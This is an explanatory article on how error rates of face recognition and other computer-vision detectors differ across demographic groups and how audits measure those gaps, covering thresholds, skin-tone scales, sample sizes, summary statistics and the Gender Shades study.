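# Differences in computer-vision error rates between demographic groups, and how they are tested

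## How a detector makes errors and why the rates can differ between groups

Computer-vision programs take an image and return a decision. Phones use them to recognise their owners, airport gates to check travellers' faces against passports, police to search custody photos for suspects, and cars to brake for people in the road. Here, "detector" means any such program. All detectors make mistakes, and their error rates often differ by race, sex, age and skin tone.

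A US government test of face recognition in 2002 suggested that programs recognised men more accurately than women, and older people more accurately than younger ones, as described in *Characterizing the Variability in Face Recognition Accuracy Relative to Race* (Krishnapriya, Vangara and colleagues, 2019). The subject drew wide public attention after 2018, when Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru reported that commercial programs for guessing a person's sex did worst on darker-skinned women. Those programs did not recognise individuals, but the New York Times ran the story under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy", and people have confused the two tasks ever since.

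### The tasks

Face detection locates faces in an image. Face analysis guesses an attribute of a face, such as sex or age. Face matching decides whether two photos show the same person. Its two forms are verification (1:1), which compares two photos with each other, as at an airport gate, and identification (1:N), which searches for a match to one photo (the probe) in a database of N photos (the gallery), such as a police watchlist. Person and object detection marks pedestrians, bicycles or traffic signs in a whole scene, where people may be forty metres away with their backs turned.

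Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US standards institute NIST, explain how face analysis programs differ from face matching programs. An analysis program sorts faces into built-in categories, such as female and male. A matching program has no particular people built in. Its neural network turns each photo into a list of numbers, and a further step compares two lists and produces a similarity score. Grother and colleagues complained that writers had widely cited two studies of sex-guessing programs as evidence about face recognition, although neither study tested a recognition program.

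A matching program's error rates can't be inferred from the errors that other programs make when guessing sex from a photo. In *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?*, Qiu, Albiero and colleagues (2021) ran three sex-guessing programs and two matching programs on about 127,000 mugshots. When they paired a photo that had the wrong sex label with a correctly labelled photo of somebody else, the similarity score tended to be lower than usual, so the matching program was less likely to mistake the two people for one. (Pairs with two wrong labels scored higher, but they were rare.) When a person's photos had a mixture of right and wrong labels, the matching program more often failed to link those photos to each other. The sex-guessing programs also made different errors from one another. Microsoft's got 440 photos of African-American men wrong, and only 169 of those were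 also mislabelled by both of the others.

A difference between groups in face matching does not necessarily mean there is one in face detection. In the mugshots that Krishnapriya and colleagues used, a standard face detector failed on 64 of 42,620 photos of African Americans (0.15%) and 14 of 10,611 photos of white people (0.13%). They found no good evidence of a difference in detection, though a small one would be hard to see with so few failures on posed photos. All four matching programs they tried on the same collection produced more false matches for African Americans. Tests on portraits provide very little evidence about pedestrian detection, where the input is a body in traffic, the training images are different, and there is no second photo to compare.

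### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Most detectors produce a score and then turn it into a decision. The operator, or more often the vendor, sets a threshold, and the decision is yes if the score is at or above it and no otherwise. The scale is arbitrary. According to NIST's 2025 slides *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, some developers use 0 to 1 and others 300 to 10,000, and a score should not be read as the probability of a match. A score of 0.9, for example, does not mean a 90% chance that two photos show the same person.

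A detector can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a yes when the ground truth is no, and a false negative is a no when the ground truth is yes. Ground truth is the answer the tester treats as correct, usually taken from records or human labellers. The names for the error rates vary by task.

| Rate | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False match rate (FMR), verification | Share of pairs showing two different people that score at or above the threshold | Strangers try 10,000 times to open a phone with their own faces, and it opens 3 times: 0.03% |
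| False non-match rate (FNMR), verification | Share of pairs showing one person that score below the threshold | Owners try 1,000 times to open their phones, and the phones stay locked 20 times: 2% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for people absent from the gallery that still return someone | 5,000 people who are not on a watchlist pass a police camera, and 5 set off an alert: 0.1% |
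| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Share of searches for people present in the gallery that return the right person | 200 people on the watchlist pass the camera, and the system correctly identifies 180: 90% |
| Miss rate, object detection | Share of labelled people or objects that the detector fails to mark | Labellers mark 400 pedestrians in street scenes, and the detector finds 340: 15% |

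The false negative identification rate (FNIR) is one minus the TPIR, so it is 10% in the watchlist example. Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which tests face recognition for the police, describes a police photo search as having two settings, the face-match threshold and the number of top matches to return (NPL, 2025). If the search returns ten matches and the right person ranks twelfth, it counts as a miss even if that person's score is above the threshold. In object detection, nobody can count the places in a street where there is no pedestrian, so testers usually report false detections per image instead of a false positive rate.

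Verification and identification figures are not interchangeable. Suppose a search is simply N separate comparisons with independent outcomes. The chance that it returns at least one stranger is then 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. An FMR of 0.003%, which looks tiny, gives an FPIR of about 26% in a gallery of 10,000. Some identification programs do not work this way, and NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the institute's running table of results, says that for those the formula fails and only a separate search test will do. Grother and colleagues found identification programs with no detectable group gap in false positives, even though such gaps were common in verification. (Who is in the gallery matters as well.)

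Raising the threshold can only remove false positives and add false negatives, and lowering it does the reverse. Operators usually choose a threshold to hit a target FPIR, often to limit how many candidates human reviewers must look at. But operators may also want more candidates. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police forces lobbied to keep using a system with known demographic gaps after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. Some criminal investigations effectively use no threshold, and the program always returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, such as 50. The FPIR is then 100% for everyone, so any difference between groups has to come from the people who look through the list.

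### One threshold, two groups

Most face recognition systems apply one fixed threshold to everyone, so error rates differ between groups whenever one group's scores are generally higher or lower than another's.

In a hypothetical verification program, scores for pairs of different people follow a normal curve with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0 in group A and 0.5 in group B. Strangers in group B therefore score as slightly more alike on average. At a threshold of 3, the false match rate is the share of each curve above 3, which is about 0.14% for A and 0.62% for B. The half-unit shift makes B's rate nearly five times A's. If scores for two photos of the same person also have standard deviation 1, with a mean of 6 in group A and 6.5 in group B, then all of B's scores are shifted upward by the same amount.

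| Threshold | FMR, group A | FMR, group B | Ratio of FMRs (B to A) | FNMR, group A | FNMR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 6.7% | 2.9 | 0.003% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 0.14% | 0.62% | 4.6 | 0.14% | 0.02% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.023% | 7.3 | 2.3% | 0.62% |

Moving the threshold from 3 to 4 makes false matches rarer for both groups, but the ratio between the groups' rates rises from 4.6 to 7.3. This happens because the curve's tail thins out faster further from the mean. Group B's mean is half a unit nearer the threshold, so its rate falls by a smaller factor, 27 compared with 43 for group A. Meanwhile, the gap between the rates shrinks from about 0.49 to 0.02 percentage points. Whether the stricter setting is "fairer" therefore depends on whether one looks at the ratio or the percentage-point gap.

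A test that produces no false positives can't show whether the false positive rate differs between groups. ID Tech Wire, a trade publication, reported on a British test of a police live camera system in which black subjects drew significantly more false positives at thresholds of 0.58 and below. There was one false positive at 0.62 and none at 0.64, and the article concluded that the higher setting completely eliminated the possibility of bias. The result supports only the narrower conclusion that false positives at 0.64 were rare for everyone in that test. The ratio between the groups' underlying rates may have grown as the threshold rose.

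The example also shows how a common kind of graph can hide a difference between groups. An error trade-off curve plots false negatives against false positives across all thresholds, and many studies have compared accuracy by drawing one curve per group. In the invented program the two curves are identical, because B has the same error rates at threshold 3.5 as A has at threshold 3. But the program runs at a single threshold, since it usually can't adjust to who is in the photo, and at threshold 3 group B has a false positive rate of 0.62%.

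Real scores behave much like this. Krishnapriya and colleagues tested four matching programs and found that all four gave African Americans higher scores than white people, both for pairs of strangers and for pairs showing one person. At a shared threshold, African Americans therefore had more false matches and fewer false non-matches. The trade-off curves hid this consistent pattern, because they favoured white people with two of the programs and African Americans with the other two. For one program, the researchers also computed d′, the distance between the mean same-person score and the mean different-person score, divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. It was 6.69 for African Americans and 6.59 for white people. (In the invented example it is 6 for both groups.) The program could therefore tell people apart about equally well in either group, even though their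 error rates differed at the shared threshold.

Better separation between same-person and different-person scores does not guarantee fewer false matches. In *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023), African-American men had the best separation (d′) of four groups, but white men had the lowest false match rate (FMR) at one threshold. Women can have higher rates of both false matches and false non-matches. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reports a matching program that, in each of three racial groups, gave women higher scores than men for pairs of strangers and lower scores for pairs showing one person, a disparity that no single threshold could have corrected.

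It is harder to explain why a group's scores shift. NIST suggests that having too few photos of a group in the training data can shift its scores and so raise false positives, even when the test photos are excellent. False negatives depend much more on how the photos are taken. For example, a camera may underexpose dark skin or point over the head of a short person.

### Who bears each error

In June 2026, CBS News reported on a Florida man who blames face recognition for his wrongful arrest. The article, *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, counts his case among more than a dozen in recent years. Wrongful arrest is a familiar harm from false positives in identification, where a bystander, perhaps nowhere near the crime, resembles somebody in a gallery. A person usually reviews the alert before an arrest, but raising the threshold may make that review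 harder. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026), people found it more difficult to spot the program's false matches at higher thresholds, because the strangers it still matched looked more alike.

In verification, the burden of a false positive falls on the legitimate user. If a phone's face recognition program has a high false match rate for some group, phones owned by people in that group are less secure, and a cousin of the owner can more easily unlock one and read the messages. A false positive can also benefit the person misidentified, as in NIST's example of a casino that mistakes a visitor for a big spender and offers free hospitality.

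Whether a gap between groups in one error rate is harmful depends on what the detector is used for. At an airport gate, a false negative means that the system fails to match a traveller to their own passport. The traveller tries again, which usually works, or queues for an officer. In a search for visa fraud, the same error helps an applicant who is hiding an earlier refusal, and the state bears the harm. When a car's detector misses a pedestrian, the person who may be injured or killed did not choose to use the system and gets no second attempt. A false positive from that detector makes the car stop needlessly, which affects its passengers and whoever is driving behind.

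### Overall accuracy and the word "bias"

Vendors often quote a single accuracy figure. In August 2026 the supermarket chain Sainsbury's suspended face recognition at a London store after a customer was falsely accused of shoplifting, even though the technology had a claimed accuracy of 99.98%. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* (2026) raises both the technology's reliability and human error, and it is unclear which was to blame. The percentage would not settle the question, because readers cannot tell from it alone which error it counts, at what threshold, or for which people.

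An overall accuracy figure can hide a difference between groups. Suppose a tester runs the invented program at threshold 3 on a million pairs of strangers, 900,000 from group A and 100,000 from group B. It makes about 1,215 false matches in A and 621 in B, so it is right 99.8% of the time, but group B accounts for a third of the errors with only a tenth of the pairs. Accuracy also combines false positives with false negatives, which can be misleading when true cases are rare. If one passer-by in 10,000 is on a watchlist, a camera that never raises an alert is 99.99% accurate. Grother and colleagues prefer to report error rates for a related reason. A fall in TPIR from 98.5% to 97% looks slight, though it doubles the number of misses. They recommend giving both the false positive and the false negative rate for each group, at the threshold in use.

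A demographic differential is a difference between groups in one of those rates when the same program is used at the same threshold. NIST prefers this term to "bias", which has too many meanings. In statistics, bias is a systematic error in an estimate, and in everyday speech it suggests prejudice. "Differential" does not imply a cause. Anyone using it also has to specify the rate and the groups, which matters because one group can have both more false matches and fewer false non-matches than another.

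The term "differential performance" has more than one meaning. *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020), a survey, uses it for a shift in scores and calls the resulting gap in error rates "differential outcomes". ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2024), the international standard for such tests, uses "differential performance" for the gap in error rates. Under the standard, testers can report the gap as a difference or a ratio, so false match rates of 1% and 3% are 2 percentage points apart or differ by a factor of 3. The standard covers only recognition, not programs that guess age, gender or emotion. It sets no limit on how large a gap is acceptable, leaving that to regulators and buyers.

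## Choosing the sample, the group labels and the statistics

An audit measures a detector's error rates for each group separately and asks whether they differ by more than chance would explain. It usually goes in this order:

1. Fix the task and the threshold, ideally the threshold that operators will use.
2. Sample the images.
3. Assign the people in them to groups.
4. Establish the ground truth.
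5. Compute false positive and false negative rates for each group and for combinations of groups.
6. Test the differences between the rates.

The order matters. A tester who chooses the threshold last, for example, can pick one at which the groups happen to agree.

Testing combinations of groups matters because gaps between them can cancel out when the groups are merged. Suppose a program misses 1% of young women and of old men, and 3% of old women and of young men. If the four groups are the same size, the miss rate is 2% for women, men, young people and old people alike, and the threefold gap appears only when the results are split by both sex and age.

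### Images, pairs and ground truth

If one group's photos come from a visa office and another's from webcams, the difference in cameras may explain a gap in miss rates. Testers therefore try to keep camera, lighting and pose the same across groups. They also need to say which photos and threshold produced each rate. In its running table for verification, NIST measures false matches on high-quality portraits, at a threshold that gives each program an overall false match rate (FMR) of 0.003%. It measures false non-matches by comparing airport entry photos with portraits, at a stricter threshold (an overall FMR of 0.001%). A program's two error rates therefore don't describe its performance at a single threshold.

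In face matching, the tester also has to decide which strangers to compare. Most programs can easily distinguish a young man from an old woman, so pairing strangers at random produces few false matches. NIST uses a harder test, pairing strangers of the same sex, age group and region of birth. In *Demographic Effects on Estimates of Automatic Face Recognition Performance*, O'Toole, Phillips and colleagues (2011) found that measured accuracy differed substantially when they varied the race of the people in the non-matching pairs.

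For identification, the make-up of the gallery has a similar effect. One gallery that NIST uses holds 94,115 women born in East Asia and 10,675 born in West Africa. An East Asian woman who is not in it has almost nine times as many chances to resemble a woman from her own region as a West African woman does. A group's FPIR depends partly on how many of its members are in the gallery, so it doesn't apply to a gallery with a different mix. Unequal numbers of probes are less of a problem, because they affect only the precision of each group's estimate.

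Ground truth for face matching usually comes from identity records. If a database holds one man under two names, a program that links his photos is right, but the tester counts a false match. Mistakes in the records matter most when the program's real errors are rare. At a false match rate of 0.003%, a million pairs of strangers yield about 30 false matches, so ten duplicate records could inflate the count by a third.

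### Assigning people to groups

Testers can ask people which group they belong to, look it up in records, infer it from country of birth, or have labellers judge it from the photo.

Self-reported labels are the natural choice for testing how a detector performs on people who identify with a group. But collecting them requires contact with the subjects, which rules them out for most photos taken from the web. Racial categories also differ between countries and change over time, and two people who choose the same category may look very different.

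Records cover far more people, but someone other than the person described may have filled them in. Howard, Laird and colleagues (2022) analysed error rates from US mugshots to which law enforcement officers had assigned demographic labels, in *Evaluating Proposed Fairness Models for Face Recognition Algorithms*. Records can be inconsistent even about sex. Of about 350,000 people in NIST's gallery, roughly 1,000 had photos with conflicting sex entries, perhaps because they had changed the sex they reported or someone had made a typing error.

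NIST has no detailed ethnicity data for its border and visa photos, so it uses country of birth as a proxy. It picks countries with little recent migration from other continents, which excludes France, Britain and the US, and groups them by region. The proxy is coarse because one country can contain many ethnic groups. Nigeria, for example, is home to Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and many smaller groups. Results for people born in West Africa also may not hold for African Americans.

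Labellers can work on any photo, but they record how a person looks to them. Schumann, Olanubi and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus and Subjectivity of Skin Tone Annotation for ML Fairness*, argue that the choice between self-report and labelling depends on whether the tester cares about users' identities or their perceived attributes. The benchmark *FACET* (2023) records "perceived gender presentation" instead of gender, on the ground that nobody can determine gender from an image alone.

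Many researchers now label skin tone instead of race because a program has access only to people's visible appearance. *FACET* warns that the two are not interchangeable. In *Skin Deep*, Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers that labelled skin tone. Four used racial terms, such as "Asian-skin", as categories. Only nine of the 50 described their procedure in detail, analysed the labels' uncertainty and reported how many people had each tone.

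### The Fitzpatrick and Monk scales

The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised his scale in 1975 to set doses of ultraviolet treatment for white patients. It had four types, defined by how easily a person burns and tans, and a 1988 version added two for darker skin. Computer-vision researchers adopted the scale after Buolamwini and Gebru used a version of it in 2018 to label faces in their audit of programs that guess a person's sex. Doctors determine a patient's type by asking questions, but computer-vision researchers usually have people rate photos, which don't show how someone tans.

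Google developed the Monk scale with the sociologist Ellis Monk and released it in 2022. The scale has ten colour swatches and no questions about how skin reacts to the sun. Monk wanted to cover a broader range of skin tones without giving labellers too many options.

Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, compared Fitzpatrick types with skin lightness measured by a calibrated colour meter. They took readings from the cheekbones of 345 volunteers, 181 black and 164 white, and asked each to choose one of six descriptions of burning and tanning. The chosen type correlated less well with measured lightness (0.51) than self-reported race did (0.68). Within each race, the correlation between type and lightness was only 0.23, so the scale mostly reflected the difference between the two races. Because the volunteers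 rated themselves, the study doesn't show how accurately labellers can assign types from photos. The researchers argue, though, that ratings made from photos shouldn't be called Fitzpatrick types.

Software that estimates skin tone from pixels did poorly too, unless the photographer controlled the conditions. The volunteers' photos were all taken in one building with standard office lighting, but with different cameras and on different days. A single person's apparent lightness varied by 38 or 39 points on average, three times the 13-point gap between the black and white averages. The correlation between the software's estimates and the meter's readings was 0.45, but rose to 0.92 with a single camera and a correction for the grey background.

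Poor measurement of skin tone can also lead to the wrong explanation for a gap. Howard and colleagues simulated face-matching scores that depended on lightness, gender and age but not on race, then tested which factors would be included in models fitted to the scores. With lightness from the meter, 97% of the models included lightness and 17% wrongly included race. With lightness from the uncontrolled photos, 29% included lightness and nearly all included race, which acted as a proxy for the poorly measured skin tone. If an audit attributes a gap to race rather than skin tone, the result may therefore reflect only noisy skin-tone labels.

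The evidence on the Monk scale is more encouraging. Schumann and colleagues photographed 19 people in varied lighting and had Monk, the scale's creator, approve the correct tone for each. They report that other labellers reliably matched his answers, even in difficult lighting. This agreement shows that Monk can teach people to use the scale, but not that their labels match measured skin colour. In *Colorimetric skin tone scale for improved accuracy and reduced perceptual bias*, Cook (2024) compared ratings on both scales with meter readings and proposed a new scale built from such readings, which proved more sensitive, consistent and accurate.

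Labellers' ratings seem to depend on where they live. In Schumann and colleagues' small study, five photographers in India and five in the US gave significantly different ratings to three of 38 photos. For the two photos the paper describes in detail, the Indian photographers chose tones 3 to 5 and the Americans 5 to 7. This is weak evidence, since 38 separate tests would produce one or two such results by chance. But a larger study with paid labellers in five regions also found systematic differences.

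The layout of the task also has an effect. Barrett and colleagues had 165 Americans mark a range of possible tones for each photo, using either scale, ordered from dark to light or from light to dark. People were generally more certain when the scale ran from dark to light. The choice of scale made no significant difference to how well they agreed. They agreed more on photos of faces than on photos of skin without a full face, possibly because a face lets labellers guess race and adjust the tone to fit. The experiment used only 23 photos, and 78% of the labellers were white, so it can't rule out an effect of the labeller's own skin tone.

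These are reasons to use several labellers from different places and keep their disagreements in the data. *FACET* does some of this by having three labellers mark every Monk tone they think fits, which gives each person in a photo a spread of tones instead of a single tone.

### How many people an audit needs

Suppose a camera correctly identifies all 111 people in a group. Groups can be this small in trials with recruited volunteers, such as those of British police cameras. The observed miss rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If it were p, the chance of no misses would be (1 − p)^111, which falls to 5% when p is about 2.7%. A camera with a true miss rate of 2% would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of a perfect score. In general, if there are no errors in n independent cases, the upper limit on the true error rate is about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the "rule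 of three".

Comparing two groups takes many more people. The usual approximation for the number of independent cases in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true error rates. The 1.96 sets a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%, meaning that the test would detect a real gap of that size four times in five. For rates of 1% and 2%, n is about 2,300. For false match rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, it is about 235,000.

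These numbers apply to every group in the comparison. An audit that splits people by two sexes, three skin tones and four age bands has 24 groups, and would need about 55,000 people to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate in any two of them. Few audits have that many, and even large collections have too few people in rare combinations. In a 2026 test of iris recognition with more than 311,000 searches, NIST omitted results for races other than black and white because the samples were too small, and couldn't study race and eye colour together because there were too few black people with light eyes.

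### Repeated photos and repeated tests

The formula assumes that the cases are independent. Ten photos of one woman are not, because whatever makes her hard to recognise in one, such as a scar or a fringe, is probably there in the others. If each person contributes m photos and the errors on any two photos of the same person have correlation ρ, the effective number of cases is the number of photos divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If 230 people contribute ten photos each and the correlation is 0.5, the 2,300 photos carry about as much information as 418 independent ones. A standard test that treats all 2,300 as independent will give a confidence interval less than half as wide as it should be.

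This problem is worse for false matches. A tester can form 19,900 pairs from 200 people, but the pairs still come from only 200 faces, and one man with a common sort of face may account for many of the errors.

Bootstrapping by person gives a confidence interval that allows for this clustering. The tester draws people at random from the sample, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. The tester includes all the photos of each person drawn and recomputes the error rates and the gap. After about a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the gaps forms the confidence interval. In matching tests, the tester has to leave out pairs formed between two copies of the same person. Howard and colleagues resampled their 345 volunteers in this way in the skin-tone simulation. The method doesn't help when the sample has no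 errors. Every resample of the 111 correctly identified people also has none, so the interval runs from zero to zero.

Testing many gaps makes false findings more likely. When two groups are equal, a test at the 5% level still wrongly shows a difference one time in twenty. Across 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The eight groups in NIST's identification test (two sexes and four regions) give 28 pairs to compare. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but detecting the same gap then takes a larger sample. It helps to name a few main comparisons in advance and treat the rest as leads for another audit.

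### Showing that a gap is small

Most audits with small groups will find no statistically significant difference. This is not evidence of equal performance, though vendors may present it that way. Suppose an audit of 500 people per group finds 5 misses in one group and 10 in the other. The difference is not significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with both equal rates and a gap of more than two points.

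An equivalence test is a better way to check whether a gap is small. Before seeing the results, the tester sets a margin, which is the largest gap too small to matter. The tester then assumes that the true gap is at least that large, and claims equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies inside the margin. A 90% interval corresponds to a test at the 5% level, though some testers use a 95% interval, which is stricter. With a margin of one percentage point, the audit of 500 people per group is inconclusive.

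A much larger audit might find miss rates of 1.0% and 1.4% among 10,000 people per group. The confidence interval for the difference would run from 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. The difference would be statistically significant but still within the margin.

Krishnapriya and colleagues tested face detection on tens of thousands of mugshots and found failure rates of 0.15% and 0.13%. If the photos were independent, the interval for the gap would run from about −0.06 to 0.10 percentage points, which would establish equivalence for anyone who had chosen a margin of 0.2 points beforehand. The margin has to be chosen in advance because anyone who knows the result can pick a margin wide enough to contain it. The choice depends on how much harm an error does in the particular use, so it can't be derived from statistics.

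### Reducing several rates to one number

Buyers who compare dozens of programs across many groups want a single figure for each. For error rates r₁ to rₙ in n groups, with mean r̄, four measures are common:

- **Difference:** highest rate − lowest rate
- **Ratio:** highest rate ÷ lowest rate
- **Worst over geometric mean:** highest rate ÷ (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)
- **Gini coefficient:** [n ÷ (n − 1)] × ΣᵢΣⱼ|rᵢ − rⱼ| ÷ (2n²r̄)

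Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure income inequality. Applied to error rates, it is 0 when all groups have the same rate and 1 when a single group has all the errors. Here are the four measures for two invented programs, along with each program's miss rates in four groups.

| | Miss rates | Difference | Ratio | Worst over geometric mean | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program P | 1%, 1%, 1%, 4% | 3 points | 4 | 2.83 | 0.43 |
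| Program Q | 1%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 4 points | 5 | 1.50 | 0.25 |

For P, the geometric mean is the fourth root of 1 × 1 × 1 × 4, or 1.41, and 4 ÷ 1.41 is 2.83. Three pairs of rates differ by 3 points, and the double sum counts each pair twice, giving 18. The mean rate is 1.75, so the Gini coefficient is (4/3) × 18 ÷ (2 × 16 × 1.75) = 0.43.

P is more equal by the difference and the ratio, and Q by the other two measures. Yet P is as good as Q for the first group, much better for the next two and slightly better for the last. Q scores well on the Gini coefficient because it performs equally badly for most groups. In their 2022 comparison of measures, Howard and colleagues give the extreme example of a program that rejects every pair of photos and so has identical error rates for everyone.

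NIST faced a similar difficulty in Interagency Report 8429, a 2022 draft on how to summarise demographic differentials. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST wanted to avoid penalising a program that has a near-zero error rate for one group and a low but higher rate for another, when a rival is less accurate for both. It found no measure ideal, but its leading candidate was the worst group's error rate divided by the geometric mean of the groups' rates. On this measure, nearly all programs scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, while scores for false matches ran from just over 6 to more than 300.

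A summary statistic also depends on which groups it includes. The vendor Corsight announced that its program had equal false match rates for men and women in black and white test groups, but in the same NIST results, the program's highest false match rate was 20.63 times the geometric mean across all the groups. Merging groups can also make a gap look smaller. For example, three groups of equal size with miss rates of 5%, 5% and 10% have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Combining the 10% group with one of the others gives rates of 5% and 7.5% and lowers the coefficient to 0.20. Howard and colleagues therefore ask testers to report the groups and their sizes.

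The ratio and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean also fail when one group has no errors, because both then require division by zero. This was one reason Howard and colleagues proposed the Gini coefficient for face recognition. Another was that false matches barely affected an older measure, which averages the largest difference in false match rates with the largest difference in false non-match rates. Across 126 programs, false matches were so much rarer than false non-matches that the difference in their rates typically had to be given 99% of the weight to affect the result equally.

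According to NIST's slides, the international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10:2024 requires two of these summary measures, the Gini coefficient and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean.

None of these figures accounts for chance, and chance makes groups look more unequal than they are. Suppose 50 groups of 500 people all have a true miss rate of 1%. In a typical audit, the worst group would show about 2% and the best about 0.2%, a tenfold ratio produced by chance alone. A summary figure needs a confidence interval and should be reported alongside the group rates.

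Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2026), in *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis*, propose measuring a gap by how hard it is to detect. They calculate the number of cases per group that a statistical test would need to find it:

N = ½ × [(z_α + z_β) ÷ (arcsin√ε₁ − arcsin√ε₂)]²

Here ε₁ and ε₂ are the two error rates, and the z values depend on the test's significance level and power. A larger N means a smaller bias. Changing the level or the power multiplies every N by the same factor, so the ranking of programs stays the same. The researchers applied the formula to published results for five face recognition programs. Three of them had these results for white women and men:

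| Program | Women matched | Men matched | Difference | Ratio of miss rates | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.67% | 86.22% | 9.56 points | 1.69 | 279 |
| 4 | 92.67% | 95.78% | 3.11 points | 1.74 | 946 |
| 5 | 95.78% | 98.78% | 3.00 points | 3.46 | 462 |

Of the five programs, the fifth was the most equal by the difference in error rates, the first by their ratio and the fourth by N. The new measure, N, is a sort of compromise between the other two. When both error rates fall, N falls if the difference stays at 10 points, so the program counts as more biased, but N rises if the ratio stays at 2, so the program counts as less biased. Near zero errors, the ratio becomes erratic, while N grows very large.

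N indicates how many cases per group a program could process before a gap became visible in the statistics, but it does not measure harm. A gap that takes 946 cases per group to detect could show up within a day at a busy airport. The formula also assumes that the two error rates are known, so an audit still has to estimate them and report the uncertainty.

### Repeating an audit after an update

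Vendors update their programs, so an old audit may not describe the new version. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, studied how reliably auditors can tell whether an update has narrowed a gap between groups. They run both versions on the same fresh, labelled cases, measure the size of each version's gap regardless of which group does better, and subtract the original's gap from the update's. They tested this method on simulated data with simple statistical models, not image programs, but the difficulties they found are general.

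Ignoring the direction of a gap biases the estimate. When two groups have equal true rates, chance pushes the measured gap above zero in some samples and below it in others. Without the sign, these errors can't cancel, so the average measured gap is positive. In one example, the original model has no gap and the updated model has a gap of 5 points. With 500 cases in one group and 2,000 in the other, the original appears to have a gap of 2 points on average, so the measured increase is only about 3 points. Averaging over ten periods makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. In 2,000 simulated audits of this kind, a standard 95% bootstrap interval contained the true change only 12% of the time, although it often showed correctly that the gap had grown.

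The choice of bootstrap interval also affects the conclusions. The percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the resampled values, and the "basic" interval reflects that range around the original estimate, so the two are equally wide. In another set of 2,000 audits, with a margin of half a percentage point, switching from percentile to basic raised the number of correct conclusions from 78 to 376 and the number of wrong ones from 3 to 43, including 13 reported reductions that had not happened. A tester who tries both and reports the more decisive one is more likely to mislead. Ceross and Zhu recommend fixing the margin before looking at the results, justifying the choice of interval, and accepting "inconclusive" as an answer.

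They also want testers to publish each group's rates before and after the update, because a gap can narrow when one group does worse. In one example, models predicted employment from US census data. Updating them narrowed the average gap in false positive rates between black and white people by 0.69 percentage points, but over the same period the false positive rate for black people was 0.56 points higher than it would have been without the updates.

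## Audits of programs that find and label faces

Most audits of commercial programs come from outsiders who can't see the code. They send photos to the vendor's service and compare its answers with the ground truth. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested programs that guess a person's sex.

### Gender Shades

The researchers built their own photo set because existing ones included few dark-skinned people. They checked two of these sets. Darker-skinned women made up 4.4% of the 500 public figures pictured in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% of the people in Adience had lighter skin.

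"Gender Shades" introduced the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, a set of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations were near opposite ends of the skin-tone range. Parliamentary websites also supplied names and posed photos that were free to use. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the set, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%.

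Three people, including both authors, labelled sex and skin type, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type. They judged sex from names, titles such as "Ms" and appearance. They used the six Fitzpatrick skin types but merged I to III into "lighter" and IV to VI into "darker", because a rating from a photo could easily be off by one type.

In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. They included Face++ because earlier work suggested that face recognition programs from Asia and the West each did better on local faces. All three services labelled each face male or female, with these error rates:

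| | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women accounted for at least 61% of each program's errors. Chance can't explain such large gaps in error rates. The set had one photo each of about 270 darker-skinned women, so the 95% confidence interval for Microsoft's 20.8% error rate on this group is roughly 16% to 26%. Microsoft's program made no errors on about 385 photos of lighter-skinned men, which puts the upper limit for that group at about 0.8%.

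Splitting the results by both sex and skin tone also showed that the programs failed in different ways. Face++ did about equally well on darker- and lighter-skinned men, so its skin-tone gap was confined to women. Its error rates for men and women together, 16.5% for darker-skinned people and 4.7% for lighter-skinned people, do not show this.

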